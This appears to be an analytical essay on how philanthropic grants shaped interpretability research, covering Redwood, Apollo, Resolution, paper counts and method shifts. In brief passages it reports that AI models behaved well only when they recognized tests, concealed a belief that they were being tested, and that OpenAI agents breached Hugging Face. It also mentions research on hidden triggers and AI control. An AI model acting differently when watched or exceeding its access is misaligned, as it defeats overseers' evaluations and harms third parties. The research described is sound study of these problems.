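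EleutherAI and FAR AI changed least. EleutherAI had interpretability researchers before the grant and continued to publish on the subject. In late 2022 Open Philanthropy gave FAR AI $625,000 in general support and only $50,000 specifically for interpretability. The general support would not obviously have stopped FAR AI from closing its interpretability program, but its researchers went on to study how a network plans its moves in the puzzle game Sokoban. FAR AI also hosts talks by researchers from elsewhere. In one, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind now prefers problems on which it can measure its progress.

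### How Redwood Research gave up interpretability

Redwood is the clearest example of what general support allows, because its leaders decided that working on interpretability had been a mistake and have described the decision in detail. Open Philanthropy made four grants to Redwood in 2021, totaling $9.42 million, and in August 2022 it granted another $10.7 million over 18 months. The published grant descriptions mention AI alignment but not interpretability.

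Redwood had about six staff in mid-2021 and planned to double its technical staff every six months. Shlegeris, its chief executive, says the plan seemed sensible partly because a lot of money was available for AI safety and many talented people wanted to work on it. Redwood had grown to about 20 people by mid-2022, including interns.

Redwood Research began with a project on training models to avoid harmful outputs, then assigned many of its staff to interpretability. Rowan Wang led its 2022 study of a circuit in GPT-2 small, after Buck Shlegeris urged Wang to find the biggest circuit yet. The study was one of the papers closest to Chris Olah's call for interpretability research, although Redwood's main grants didn't require it to work on interpretability.

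Redwood became less confident when its researchers began to measure how good such explanations were using causal scrubbing, a method its residents also used. Suppose a model's prediction error is normally 2.0, but is 4.0 when researchers scramble all its activity and 3.2 when they scramble only the activity that is irrelevant according to the explanation. The explanation then accounts for (4.0 − 3.2)/(4.0 − 2.0), or 40%, of the model's performance. Redwood applied the method to several explanations that people had considered good, and the scores were unimpressive.

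Greenblatt tried to explain how small models decide whether the next word should be "is" or "was". He chose this behavior because it mattered to the model's overall performance, whereas he thought other researchers tended to choose behaviors that were easy to explain. He rewrote each model as a sum of terms. The first-order terms give the effect of each earlier word by itself, the second-order terms give the effect of pairs of words, and so on. He found a great many small rules, some of which partly canceled others, and no short way to write them down.

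Greenblatt cautions that the models were small and sometimes unusual, and that he made mistakes. Most of the research was never published, so other people couldn't check it or learn from it. General support makes it easy for a group to abandon a disappointing project without writing it up. A project grant might have required a report, though the funder wouldn't necessarily have published it.

In December 2022, during a break in Redwood's interpretability residency, Shlegeris considered whether interpretability was worth a large part of Redwood's effort and became much more skeptical. He and Greenblatt now agree that it wasn't. Shlegeris said "what we should have done is not do interpretability", though he believes such research can still be useful for other reasons.

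Redwood was then about four months into its 18-month grant, with about $8.3 million left if it spent the money evenly. Had the grant been for interpretability, Redwood would have had to renegotiate it or spend the rest on research its leaders no longer believed in. Instead, in early 2023 it looked for problems where methods that used a model's internals should beat black-box methods. In one project, on detecting hidden triggers for bad behavior, simple baselines did better than the elaborate methods the team had tried first. Later that year Redwood turned to AI control.

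In June 2023, Open Philanthropy gave Redwood another $5.3 million in general support, and Redwood's control research later became far better funded than its interpretability work had been. According to Stan, by September 2026 Redwood was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and OpenAI had brought it in to help investigate a breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. Redwood therefore kept its main donor after it left interpretability, which suggests that Open Philanthropy's main goal was not to have people work on circuits.

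Redwood's staff had less freedom than its leaders. Some people left because they were excited about interpretability and Redwood no longer was, and others left when different projects went badly. Redwood had four full-time staff by the time it wrote its first control paper, and it later shrank to the two men on the podcast. They had also considered dissolving the organization and joining AI companies, so they told employees who asked that their jobs were not secure. Redwood had grown again, to 12 full-time employees, when they recorded the podcast.

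Shlegeris also felt constrained in how he spent general support. He describes hesitating to spend $1 million on a dataset that he thought might be worth $10 million to Open Philanthropy, in case he could have got it for half the price. He didn't feel as secure about future funding as his friends at Open Philanthropy thought he should. A funder that puts no restrictions on a grant can still affect how the recipient spends it, because the recipient will need more money later.

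### Apollo Research's unfinished plan

Apollo Research's move away from interpretability is harder to explain, because the organization had wanted to do more of it. Its *18-month update* (2024) describes a team with two research projects, one of which tested whether probes and other white-box methods can detect deception by AI agents. Early results suggested that probes could be one safeguard among several but weren't reliable enough alone.

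The other project was a new method, parameter decomposition. Apollo wanted to split a network's weights, rather than its activity, into simple parts, only a few of which the network needs for any given input. For example, a layer that doubles its first input and triples its second has a weight matrix with 2 and 3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This matrix is the sum of one matrix containing only the 2 and another containing only the 3. On the input (1, 0), the first matrix alone gives the correct output, (2, 0), so the second isn't needed. Separating mechanisms is far harder in a real network, where many of them share the same weights. After six months, Apollo had encouraging results only on toy models.

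Apollo also argued for funding this work outside the AI companies. It thought that current methods had serious flaws and that most interpretability research closely followed the companies' directions. It wanted to become an independent center for testing and improving methods, and hoped a large funder would pay for this. A large philanthropic donor had already commissioned Apollo to propose a program to support the whole field, which led to the review by Sharkey and colleagues.

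As of December 2024, Apollo typically had about nine months of spending in reserve. It was still looking for donors who would commit at least $1 million a year for the long term, and its leaders complained that fundraising took a lot of time away from research and management. Nine months is a short time to get a method that works on toy models to work on a language model. Apollo could also expect faster returns from its evaluations, which companies and governments were already paying for.

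LessWrong's *Apollo Research (org)* dates Apollo's first paper on parameter decomposition to January 2025. Lee Sharkey, the Apollo co-founder who led its interpretability work, then left for Goodfire. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It cited growing demand for its safety research and evaluations, and raised money from investors to build products for monitoring AI agents. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes teams for scheming, monitoring and governance, but none for interpretability.

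The company bought intellectual property from the old nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuation firm. The nonprofit was to spend its remaining money on its mission, for example the field of evaluations, research on scheming, and policy. These examples don't include interpretability, so even the philanthropic money left from Apollo's first years may fund other work.

General support allowed this change, as it had allowed Redwood's, but the reasons seem different. Redwood's leaders lost faith in their research, while Apollo's still believed in theirs at the end of 2024. A large, steady grant for interpretability might have kept the team at Apollo, though Sharkey might have preferred Goodfire anyway. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $251,000 in general support in 2024, which was useful but far too little for the research center Apollo had in mind.

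### Timaeus and Resolution

Timaeus began with funding from a small group of Manifund regrantors. In its launch announcement, it said it would focus mainly on research and training researchers, starting with developmental interpretability and singular learning theory, and that it expected to broaden its agenda. Later funding was general support, not tied to a particular project, so none of its known terms were an obstacle when Timaeus decided to merge.

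In June 2026 it joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team to form a nonprofit called Sequent, soon renamed Resolution. The founders include Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. They wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and $100 million to $150 million in initial funding.

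Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is worth $160 million, according to Resolution. Of this, $108 million is firm, and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The firm part is 69 times Open Philanthropy's January 2025 grant to Timaeus. Coefficient Giving is the only initial funder, though Resolution hopes to add others once it has results.

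The founders argue that a large organization is easier to fund than several small ones and can spread the cost of security and automation across its projects. They want AI models to do much of the mathematics and run many of the experiments, which takes a lot of computing power. They also expect progress in one kind of theory to help with others, and think researchers will notice these connections sooner if they share a building.

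At the launch, Resolution listed five areas that interested the founders. None is called interpretability.

| Area | What it covers | Overlap with interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI on tasks people can't easily check, for instance by having two models debate | Little |
| Learning theory | How training shapes a network, including Timaeus's work | Substantial |
| Heuristic arguments | What models know, and the chance of rare behavior | Some |
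| Game theory | How agents behave when they interact, and how to design rules for them | Little |
| Personas | Simple patterns underlying a model's behavior | Some, if researchers look at internals |

Resolution has not published a budget by area, and it planned to begin with only some of the five. If it divided the firm $108 million equally among them, learning theory would get $21.6 million, and the three areas with some overlap would together get about $65 million. The equal split is arbitrary, but even $21.6 million is about five times the strictest count of interpretability funding for 2022 to 2025. Resolution could therefore be one of the larger philanthropic supporters of research related to interpretability, even if it is mainly an alignment theory organization.

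Timaeus's research on how networks develop is now, however, one part of a larger attempt to make AI safe. The founders say that their theory might show when during training to intervene to change a model's behavior, but not what the behavior should be, for which they look to scalable oversight. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, calls Timaeus an "alignment theory startup" and doesn't call it an interpretability group, which fits this reading, although singular learning theory was always part of its work.

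The program has also moved further toward theory since the launch. Resolution added a team for agent foundations, which studies how idealized agents reason and make decisions. A member writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that joining doesn't mean endorsing everything else at Resolution. The new team had worried that automating alignment research might also speed up AI in general. Resolution's directors are supposed to have considerable control over research and hiring in their own areas, so such disagreement needn't be a problem. Their control also means that interpretability's share will depend heavily on which directors Resolution recruits.

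The two known conditions on the $52 million, about a third of the grant, concern growth rather than topics or results. Redwood's history suggests some caution, since Shlegeris wishes he had worked out what Redwood should do before hiring so many people. The comparison is limited because Resolution starts with more experienced leaders and a clearer program, and can do a lot with the guaranteed $108 million. But the conditions still give it a reason to expand.

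The merger may make it harder for newcomers to enter the field. Training was a central purpose of Timaeus, but Resolution doesn't plan to recruit or develop people who still need substantial mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that they may hurt these people, especially if they hire the experienced researchers who would otherwise have supervised them. They plan to fund outside research through a small regranting budget within the $108 million, and to publish openly by default.

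### Researchers who left for companies

Sharkey took his research program with him to Goodfire. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, his team there has worked on parameter decomposition, including the version he developed at Apollo and a later one. Work that began at a philanthropically funded nonprofit therefore continued with venture capital. Goodfire's *Our Series B* announces a $150 million investment that valued the company at $1.25 billion, and lists Eric Schmidt, one of the donors behind Schmidt Sciences, among the investors.

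Marks moved from Bau's lab to Anthropic. Fabien Roger, one of the three researchers left at Redwood before it grew again, also joined Anthropic. Neel Nanda had already gone from independent research to Google DeepMind. These are well-known cases, so they can't show how often grant recipients leave. By the time he left, Roger had also been working on control and on hidden messages in models' writing, so his departure was a loss to independent safety research more than to interpretability.

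Such a departure may still serve the donor's aims. A company can offer access to its best models, and researchers there may continue to publish, as Marks and Nanda have. If the aim is to make those models safer, $116,072 for a postdoc who then spends years studying them at Anthropic may be well spent. But Anthropic might have hired Marks anyway, and it can afford to train its own staff. Departures also undermine Apollo's reason for wanting philanthropic money, which was to have good researchers who chose their work independently of the companies.

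Low pay is part of the problem. In 2024, Apollo wanted more money partly to make its salaries less uncompetitive. Resolution says it will pay well above usual nonprofit and university salaries, though it won't match the value of shares in a leading AI company. Redwood's Shlegeris thinks it plausible that some of Anthropic's many safety researchers should quit and join Redwood, but he wasn't confident enough to try to persuade the ones he most wanted.

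## Whether funding changed which methods researchers pursued

Philanthropic grants seem to have had more effect on how many researchers could take up each new method than on which methods the field took up. Interpretability researchers have changed their main methods twice since 2020. Many took up circuits and then sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and from 2025 many turned to practical tests and simpler tools. Teams at the AI companies, which don't depend on philanthropists, changed at least as much as researchers on grants, and often earlier.

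If money had driven the choice of methods, one would expect three things:

- Topics shift after a call for proposals and not before.
- Researchers who get grants shift more than similar researchers who don't.
- Groups that take no grants shift less.

A popular method spreads with or without grants, so measuring a funder's effect requires comparing grantees with similar researchers who weren't funded. Suppose 20 grantees increase the share of their papers about circuits from 10% to 50% after a call, while 20 similar applicants whom the funder narrowly rejected go from 10% to 40%. The rejected applicants' share rose by 30 percentage points without grants, so the grants account for about 10 points of the grantees' 40-point increase. That estimate could be too low if the rejected applicants had planned new projects to suit the call or used software that grantees released for free, because the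 funder would then have changed their research too.

Nobody seems to have published figures like these for interpretability. The available evidence consists of the order of events, some paper counts and the careers of a few researchers.

### Which came first

| Date | Philanthropic funders | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | | Olah and colleagues publish the first Circuits article |
| October 2021 | Open Philanthropy invites proposals to reverse engineer networks | |
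| December 2021 | | Anthropic publishes a paper on circuits in transformers |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy announces its awards | |
| Autumn 2023 | Several authors of an early SAE paper have small grants | Anthropic publishes its own SAE results |
| May 2024 | | Anthropic applies SAEs to a much larger model |
| July 2024 | | Google DeepMind releases the Gemma Scope SAEs |
| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy asks for black-box comparisons and gives small SAE improvements low priority | |
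| March 2025 | | Google DeepMind puts less weight on SAEs |
| December 2025 | | Google DeepMind explains its "pragmatic" program |
| May 2026 | Schmidt Sciences closes its call on detecting deception | Anthropic publishes a way to translate a model's activity into text |
| December 2026 | | Anthropic's interpretability team announces new priorities |

The first Circuits article appeared 19 months before Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, and Olah worked on both. The 2025 call came only a month before Google DeepMind's decision, and DeepMind's team had already spent much of the previous year on SAEs.

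### Circuits and SAEs, 2020 to 2024

The number of papers also started to rise before any grantee could have spent money from the 2021 call. A July 2026 study of AI safety's history counted preprints by searching titles and abstracts for particular terms. It used one search for interpretability, which covered mechanistic interpretability, SAEs and probes, and another for AI safety as a whole. The shares below are rough because some interpretability papers may not appear in the AI safety count.

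| Year | Interpretability papers | AI safety papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | not given | |
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 20% |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19% |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14% |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 12% |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17% |

The number of interpretability papers doubled in 2021, but Open Philanthropy didn't publish its call for proposals until that October. The number grew by only 17% in 2022, when the grants were awarded. Research takes time, so the faster growth in 2023 and 2024 could partly reflect the grants. But the number of AI safety papers grew even faster in those years, and interpretability's share of them fell from 20% to 12%. If the call had drawn many safety researchers into interpretability, that share should have risen, unless it would have fallen further without the call. This evidence is inconclusive because the early counts are small and none of the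 counts separate papers by method, such as probes or circuits.

The timing of work on SAEs is more consistent with funders having had an influence. SAEs resemble the "unfolding" that Olah had asked for in 2021, and researchers with small grants were trying them two years later. But Anthropic was working on the same problem with its own money, and published its results within weeks of theirs. Google DeepMind then put much of its team's effort into SAEs in 2024. Groups without grants therefore shifted about as much as those with them.

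This comparison is complicated by philanthropic grants that had helped some of the companies' researchers earlier in their careers, including Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy at DeepMind. If those grants made DeepMind's interpretability team larger or better, they also had some effect on its SAE research. But they seem unlikely to have led the team to choose SAEs, since hardly anyone was using SAEs on language models when Open Philanthropy paid Nanda.

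It is hard to tell whether grantees shifted more than similar researchers, because nobody outside Open Philanthropy knows whom it rejected in 2022. The best-documented recipients mostly continued in directions they had already taken. MATS fellows changed direction much faster. Mechanistic interpretability's share of their work appears to have nearly doubled in late 2023, two years after the call for proposals and just as the sparse autoencoder papers were coming out. Donors had paid for their places, but the fellows and their mentors seem to have been reacting to new results.

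### Thirty-seven times more papers than the money predicts

The July 2026 study also compared papers with grants. It covers 323 events from 2005 to mid-2026, including 79 itemized grants, each a stated amount to a particular recipient in a particular year. These grants total $763.6 million, of which $680.0 million is linked to a research direction. To avoid counting the same dollars twice, the comparison excludes funders' annual totals, along with venture capital.

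Only $1.04 million of the itemized funding is listed under interpretability. The study predicts how many papers each research direction would produce by multiplying its funding by the field's average number of papers per dollar. Interpretability has 36.9 times as many papers as predicted, the highest ratio of any direction in the field.

The ratio of 36.9 depends heavily on the $1.04 million funding estimate, which is much too low. Grants whose stated purpose names interpretability total at least $4.35 million. Multiplying 36.9 by $1.04 million gives $38.4 million, the funding at which the predicted number of papers would match the actual number. Dividing $38.4 million by any other funding estimate gives the corrected ratio for that estimate, if the field's average stays the same.

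| Money counted | Total | Actual papers divided by predicted papers |
|---|---|---|
| The study's itemized grants | $1.04M | 37 |
| Grants whose stated purpose names interpretability | $4.35M | 9 |
| Also an estimated share of Open Philanthropy's 2022 awards | $8.6M | 4.5 |
| Also related training, and all support for organizations that do some interpretability | $41M | 0.9 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size with the strict count and disappears with the broadest one. The broadest count is too high because it includes everything FAR AI does, but the true ratio is probably still well below 37.

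General support is also hard to assign to a single method. The study appears to count Open Philanthropy's grants to Redwood Research as funding for AI control, including $20.1 million from 2021 and 2022. Redwood had many of its staff working on interpretability in that period and turned to control only in 2023. If a quarter of the $20.1 million paid for interpretability, the study's total for interpretability would be about $6.1 million and the ratio about 6. The same labeling seems to partly explain the study's finding that money for control arrived before the papers did.

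The study found 1,120 interpretability papers from 2022 to 2025, so $4.35 million works out to about $3,900 per paper, or roughly three weeks of a MATS stipend. Even allowing for the undercount, grants specifically for interpretability can't have paid for most of this research. Companies, universities and general support must have paid for nearly all of it. If these grants had a large effect on methods, it was through something that many other researchers used, such as a free library or a former fellow's teaching.

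### What it costs to redirect a scientist

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. He used data from the US National Institutes of Health, which sometimes requests applications on topics it chooses. He looked at how a scientist's decision to apply depended on the money available and on how similar the topic was to the scientist's earlier work. His model accounted for competition among applicants, since a large sum is less attractive if it draws many strong rivals.

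Similarity mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. In the 2018 version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that changing a scientist's direction by one standard deviation, which he called a qualitatively small difference, takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. These figures imply a starting amount of about $333,000 a year.

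By that standard, Open Philanthropy's 2022 awards were small. They averaged about $692,000 per recipient for at most two years, so a typical recipient may have had around $350,000 a year. Researchers also have to decide what to propose before they know whether they will win. If an applicant has one chance in four, an offer of $350,000 a year is worth about $88,000 a year in advance. One would expect a call like this to attract people whose work was already close to the topic and to barely move anyone else, which is roughly what happened with David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov. (Roger Grosse is an odder case, because he seems to have won an award without moving much closer to the topic.)

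The dollar figure probably doesn't apply to interpretability research. Biomedical scientists may need new equipment, materials and specialized staff to change topics, while many interpretability researchers need only different software. Joseph Bloom, for example, switched to SAEs partway through a $25,000 grant. Myers's standard deviation also describes the spread of biomedical topics, and nobody has worked out how far apart circuits and probes would be on that scale.

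The estimate is even less informative about newcomers. Scientists who have built a career on one subject have a lot to lose by leaving it, but a student choosing a first project doesn't. A $12,000 fellowship might therefore influence a newcomer's methods more than a much larger grant would influence a professor's. The evidence from MATS fits this explanation better than it fits the idea that calls for proposals redirected established labs.

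Paying researchers to change direction can be worthwhile even when it is expensive. Myers found that the targeted grants attracted scientists who were more productive, which might more than make up for the extra cost. A funder could likewise do some good by attracting better people to a topic, even if few of them changed direction much.

### The turn toward practical tests

In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* and announced that it would put less weight on SAEs. Team members gave a fuller account that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They write that they had judged SAEs mainly on how accurately these reconstructed a model's activity for a given level of sparsity. They made progress on this measure but couldn't tell what the progress meant, because nobody knew how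 small the error had to be for SAEs to be good enough for any particular purpose.

The team learned more from tasks with a clear result. They had predicted that a probe built from a few SAE features would hold up better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly wrong. SAEs also gave poor results when researchers used them to remove knowledge from a model. They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). SAEs did better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a representation of whether the model can recall facts about a given person or thing. The team decided SAEs were useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

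Open Philanthropy asked for much the same comparisons in its February 2025 call. The call probably didn't prompt these ones, given how long the team had already worked on SAEs. Open Philanthropy's guide also cited earlier disappointing results with SAEs, so the funder and the company were probably responding to similar results, and Open Philanthropy may have been following researchers more than leading them.

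In the December 2025 program, Nanda and colleagues go further by starting from a problem that matters for safety and choosing a "proxy task", something they can measure on today's models that would show progress on the problem. They try prompting, steering and probes before anything more complicated. When they explore without a task in mind, they aim to know within two weeks whether an idea is promising.

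Their main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activity, and the rate rose to about 8%. Directions from SAEs worked no better than ordinary steering, although better directions were one of the things people had hoped SAEs would provide. (The subtracted direction might also have contained something that causes bad behavior. The DeepMind team doubts this but thinks it's worth checking.)

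DeepMind's researchers deny that they changed course to prove their value to Google, and say they have a lot of freedom. But they thank nine researchers outside the company by name for making these arguments earlier and influencing them. At least four of the nine had received money from Open Philanthropy or worked on its grants: Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood, Sam Marks as a postdoc in Bau's lab, and Christopher Potts at Stanford. Redwood's general support had paid for some of the disappointing experiments that made Shlegeris and Greenblatt skeptical. This is some of the better evidence that philanthropic money affected methods at a company, though the money did so by supporting people who then formed their own opinions. Open Philanthropy could hardly have planned this, and some of the nine would surely have reached the same views with other funding.

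Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed at a full account of how models work, changed its priorities later. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, it moved over the previous year toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text will miss more. Another is the need to find out why Anthropic's models have misbehaved in ways that affected real people and systems. Lindsey doesn't mention outside funders, and there is no obvious reason why a funding call would have influenced a company with Anthropic's revenue.

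The prediction that groups without grants shift less therefore fails for the companies, as it did for SAEs. Grantees can't yet be compared with others because the funders haven't said who won grants under the newer calls. The shift may also be smaller outside the companies than the announcements suggest. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 33 papers on reverse engineering and 11 on detecting lies and deception. Many of the 2025 papers must have come from projects started before that year's call, so a funder's effect on topics might only show up in papers from 2026 and 2027.

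### What else could explain the changes

The order of events best fits the explanation that the companies led. Anthropic and DeepMind can run experiments on models that few outsiders can study, and in 2024 Apollo Research complained that most interpretability research closely followed the companies' directions. The jump at MATS in late 2023 also fits this explanation. However, the best-known MATS mentor in interpretability also worked at DeepMind, so a company's influence is hard to separate from a popular teacher's.

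The low cost of a first project helps explain why newcomers chose interpretability over research that needs a large model, but not why they chose SAEs in particular. The availability of free SAEs may explain that choice, and philanthropists paid for part of the software that made them easy to use. Among the explanations other than direct funding, funders played the largest part in this one. But Bloom began his SAE library because he already wanted to work on SAEs, so the tools probably helped the method spread rather than started it.

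Intellectual appeal was probably important as well. Nanda and colleagues admit to a strong bias toward fancy and satisfying techniques, which they think most interpretability researchers share. They also suspect that safety researchers who enjoy empirical science were more likely to enter the field. These tastes could explain much of the enthusiasm for circuits and SAEs without any influence from funders. They explain less of the decline, since researchers' results changed in early 2025 while their tastes presumably did not.

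Researchers may also have turned to SAEs because of scientific beliefs, one of which may have been wrong. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata writes that interpretability researchers began by studying networks directly and switched to decomposing them because individual neurons seemed to respond to a jumble of unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks he and much of the field misread this evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% are after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same network size and training data.

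Anthropic has since tested how useful plain neurons are. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. If plain neurons turn out to be good enough for most purposes, some of the work on SAEs was unnecessary. Funders who paid for SAE tools would have prolonged or expanded that work, but the companies would have made the same mistake. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which is funded by venture capital, so a return to neurons wouldn't be a philanthropic project either.

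### Did interpretability take too much effort?

Some critics think interpretability, whatever caused its growth, took effort away from other AI safety work that would have done more good. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued this in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He reviewed the ways interpretability might reduce risks from AI and found almost all of them unconvincing.

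Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a related case against mechanistic interpretability two years later in AI Frontiers. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They also argue that a useful explanation has to be short. A large model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. It would leave out unusual cases, which are often where the danger is.

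Hendrycks and Hiscott then review the field's record. Pictures of what a neuron responds to looked convincing, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an input that mattered, but in one study they barely changed when researchers randomized some of the network's layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months on a circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott count SAEs as the latest disappointment and conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should get fewer resources.

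The argument about length is weaker than it first appears, because nobody has to understand a whole model at once. An auditor who wants to know why a model lied in one conversation only needs an explanation of that lie. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Nanda and colleagues largely accept it, since they think networks combine some clear structure with a long tail of messy rules that researchers have hardly begun to explain. They no longer aim for near-complete reverse engineering themselves, though they don't want everyone else to stop pursuing it.

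They disagree that the field has achieved little, citing probes that help detect misuse and audits in which researchers uncovered a hidden goal in a model. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda set a more modest target than full understanding. He thought that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still help if other safety methods filled the gaps.

A newer method also suggests that "roughly nonexistent" is too harsh. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the information in the activity. Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found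 cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

This is a good reply to the claim that interpretability is useless, but a poor defense of tracing circuits, which the method doesn't do. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend one kind of research on model internals, representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns across many neurons and which Hendrycks helped develop. If interpretability is defined broadly enough to include it, they want to move money within the field as well as out of it.

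Whether too much was spent on interpretability depends on the measure. Grants that name interpretability made up less than 0.2% of AI safety giving in 2025, which is hard to call excessive. Researchers' time is a better measure. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents work on reverse engineering alone. At $150,000 each, they would cost $15 million to $30 million a year. The $4.35 million in named grants, spread over four years, would have employed about seven of them. DeepMind's researchers find it hard to tell whether reverse engineering is overcrowded, but they think an additional researcher should probably do something more practical.

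Even if there was too much of this work, funders didn't necessarily cause it. Hendrycks and Hiscott attribute the attention partly to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers", but they don't identify a grant or show what anyone would have studied without it. In a comment on the DeepMind team's post, a critic who is apparently Hendrycks blames a culture of "genius worship" around Olah. Open Philanthropy contributed to Olah's standing when it had him define interpretability for its 2021 call. But he was already well known for Circuits, and the company researchers who followed him weren't applying to Open Philanthropy for money.

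The funders' behavior in 2025 also counts against the charge. A month before DeepMind lost interest in SAEs, Open Philanthropy told applicants that small improvements to them were a low priority. Giving to AI safety was rising quickly, so a funder attached to SAEs could easily have kept the work going. The charge is more plausible for training, where donors paid for hundreds of places in programs with many interpretability mentors. Even there, MATS chose to reduce interpretability's share while applicants still wanted more of it.

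Other critics worry that the field has become too practical. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their discoveries would be useful, and that researchers who insist on a plan for impact will miss such discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps. The DeepMind team thinks the first commenter might be right, and would like part of the field to keep doing research out of curiosity. Because DeepMind and Anthropic are both concentrating on nearer-term uses, philanthropists may now have more influence over whether anyone attempts full reverse engineering than they did when the companies were paying for it.

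## Who received the money and who was left out

Two groups of researchers study how language models work internally, one that grew out of research on human language and one that grew out of worries about dangerous AI. Most of the philanthropists who fund interpretability share the second group's worries, but many of their grants went to academics outside that group.

### Two communities, similar methods

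The older group works in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. From about 2016 its members examined what neural networks learn about grammar and meaning. They had a popular workshop by 2018 and a dedicated conference track by 2020. The other group formed around Chris Olah's research on image classifiers, which moved to language models in 2021. Many of its members joined from outside NLP, or outside machine learning, because they thought AI could cause a catastrophe. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops.

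Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe tell this history in *Mechanistic?*. They assign a paper to the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or through AI alignment, and to the older group if its lead authors have close ties to NLP's interpretability researchers. Sorting papers by method instead would not work because the two groups use nearly the same methods.

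In *activation patching*, a researcher records a model's activity on one prompt, then runs a second prompt and overwrites one layer's activity with the recording. Suppose the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If its preference for "Paris" over "Rome" is +4 on the first prompt, −4 on the second and +2 after the overwriting, then overwriting the layer restored (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 75%, of the difference. The layer probably carries much of the information about which landmark the prompt names.

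Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first uses of this technique on neural networks to two papers from 2020, one of them by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. In his 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda credited the technique to the fact-editing paper by David Bau, Yonatan Belinkov and others. He also classed the technique as mechanistic but the paper as non-mechanistic, a distinction that is hard to defend on technical grounds.

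Newcomers who didn't read the older work also missed its warnings about probes. NLP researchers had found that many probes appeared to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network's representations, and by 2019 they were debating which baselines to use. Open Philanthropy was still explaining such a control to applicants in 2025.

Some NLP researchers complained publicly. Yoav Artzi said one finding was probably not new. Belinkov welcomed a paper by Dan Hendrycks and others on steering models, but said it ignored about five years of relevant research. Hendrycks has since become a leading critic of mechanistic interpretability and its funders. Artzi and Belinkov had both received Open Philanthropy awards in 2022, Artzi for work on human feedback. The awards came before the complaints, so they don't show that Open Philanthropy rewards its critics, but it had clearly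 funded people who owed little to the mechanistic community.

### Did money spread the label?

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the older group began calling its work "mechanistic" partly because of money and students. They note that charities linked to effective altruism had given out millions for mechanistic interpretability, and they quote a professor who found that incoming doctoral students were most excited about it.

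This shows that researchers had a reason to adopt the label, but not that they adopted it for that reason. Saphra and Wiegreffe didn't survey people who had changed their terminology, and a researcher might use a fashionable word so that more people find the paper.

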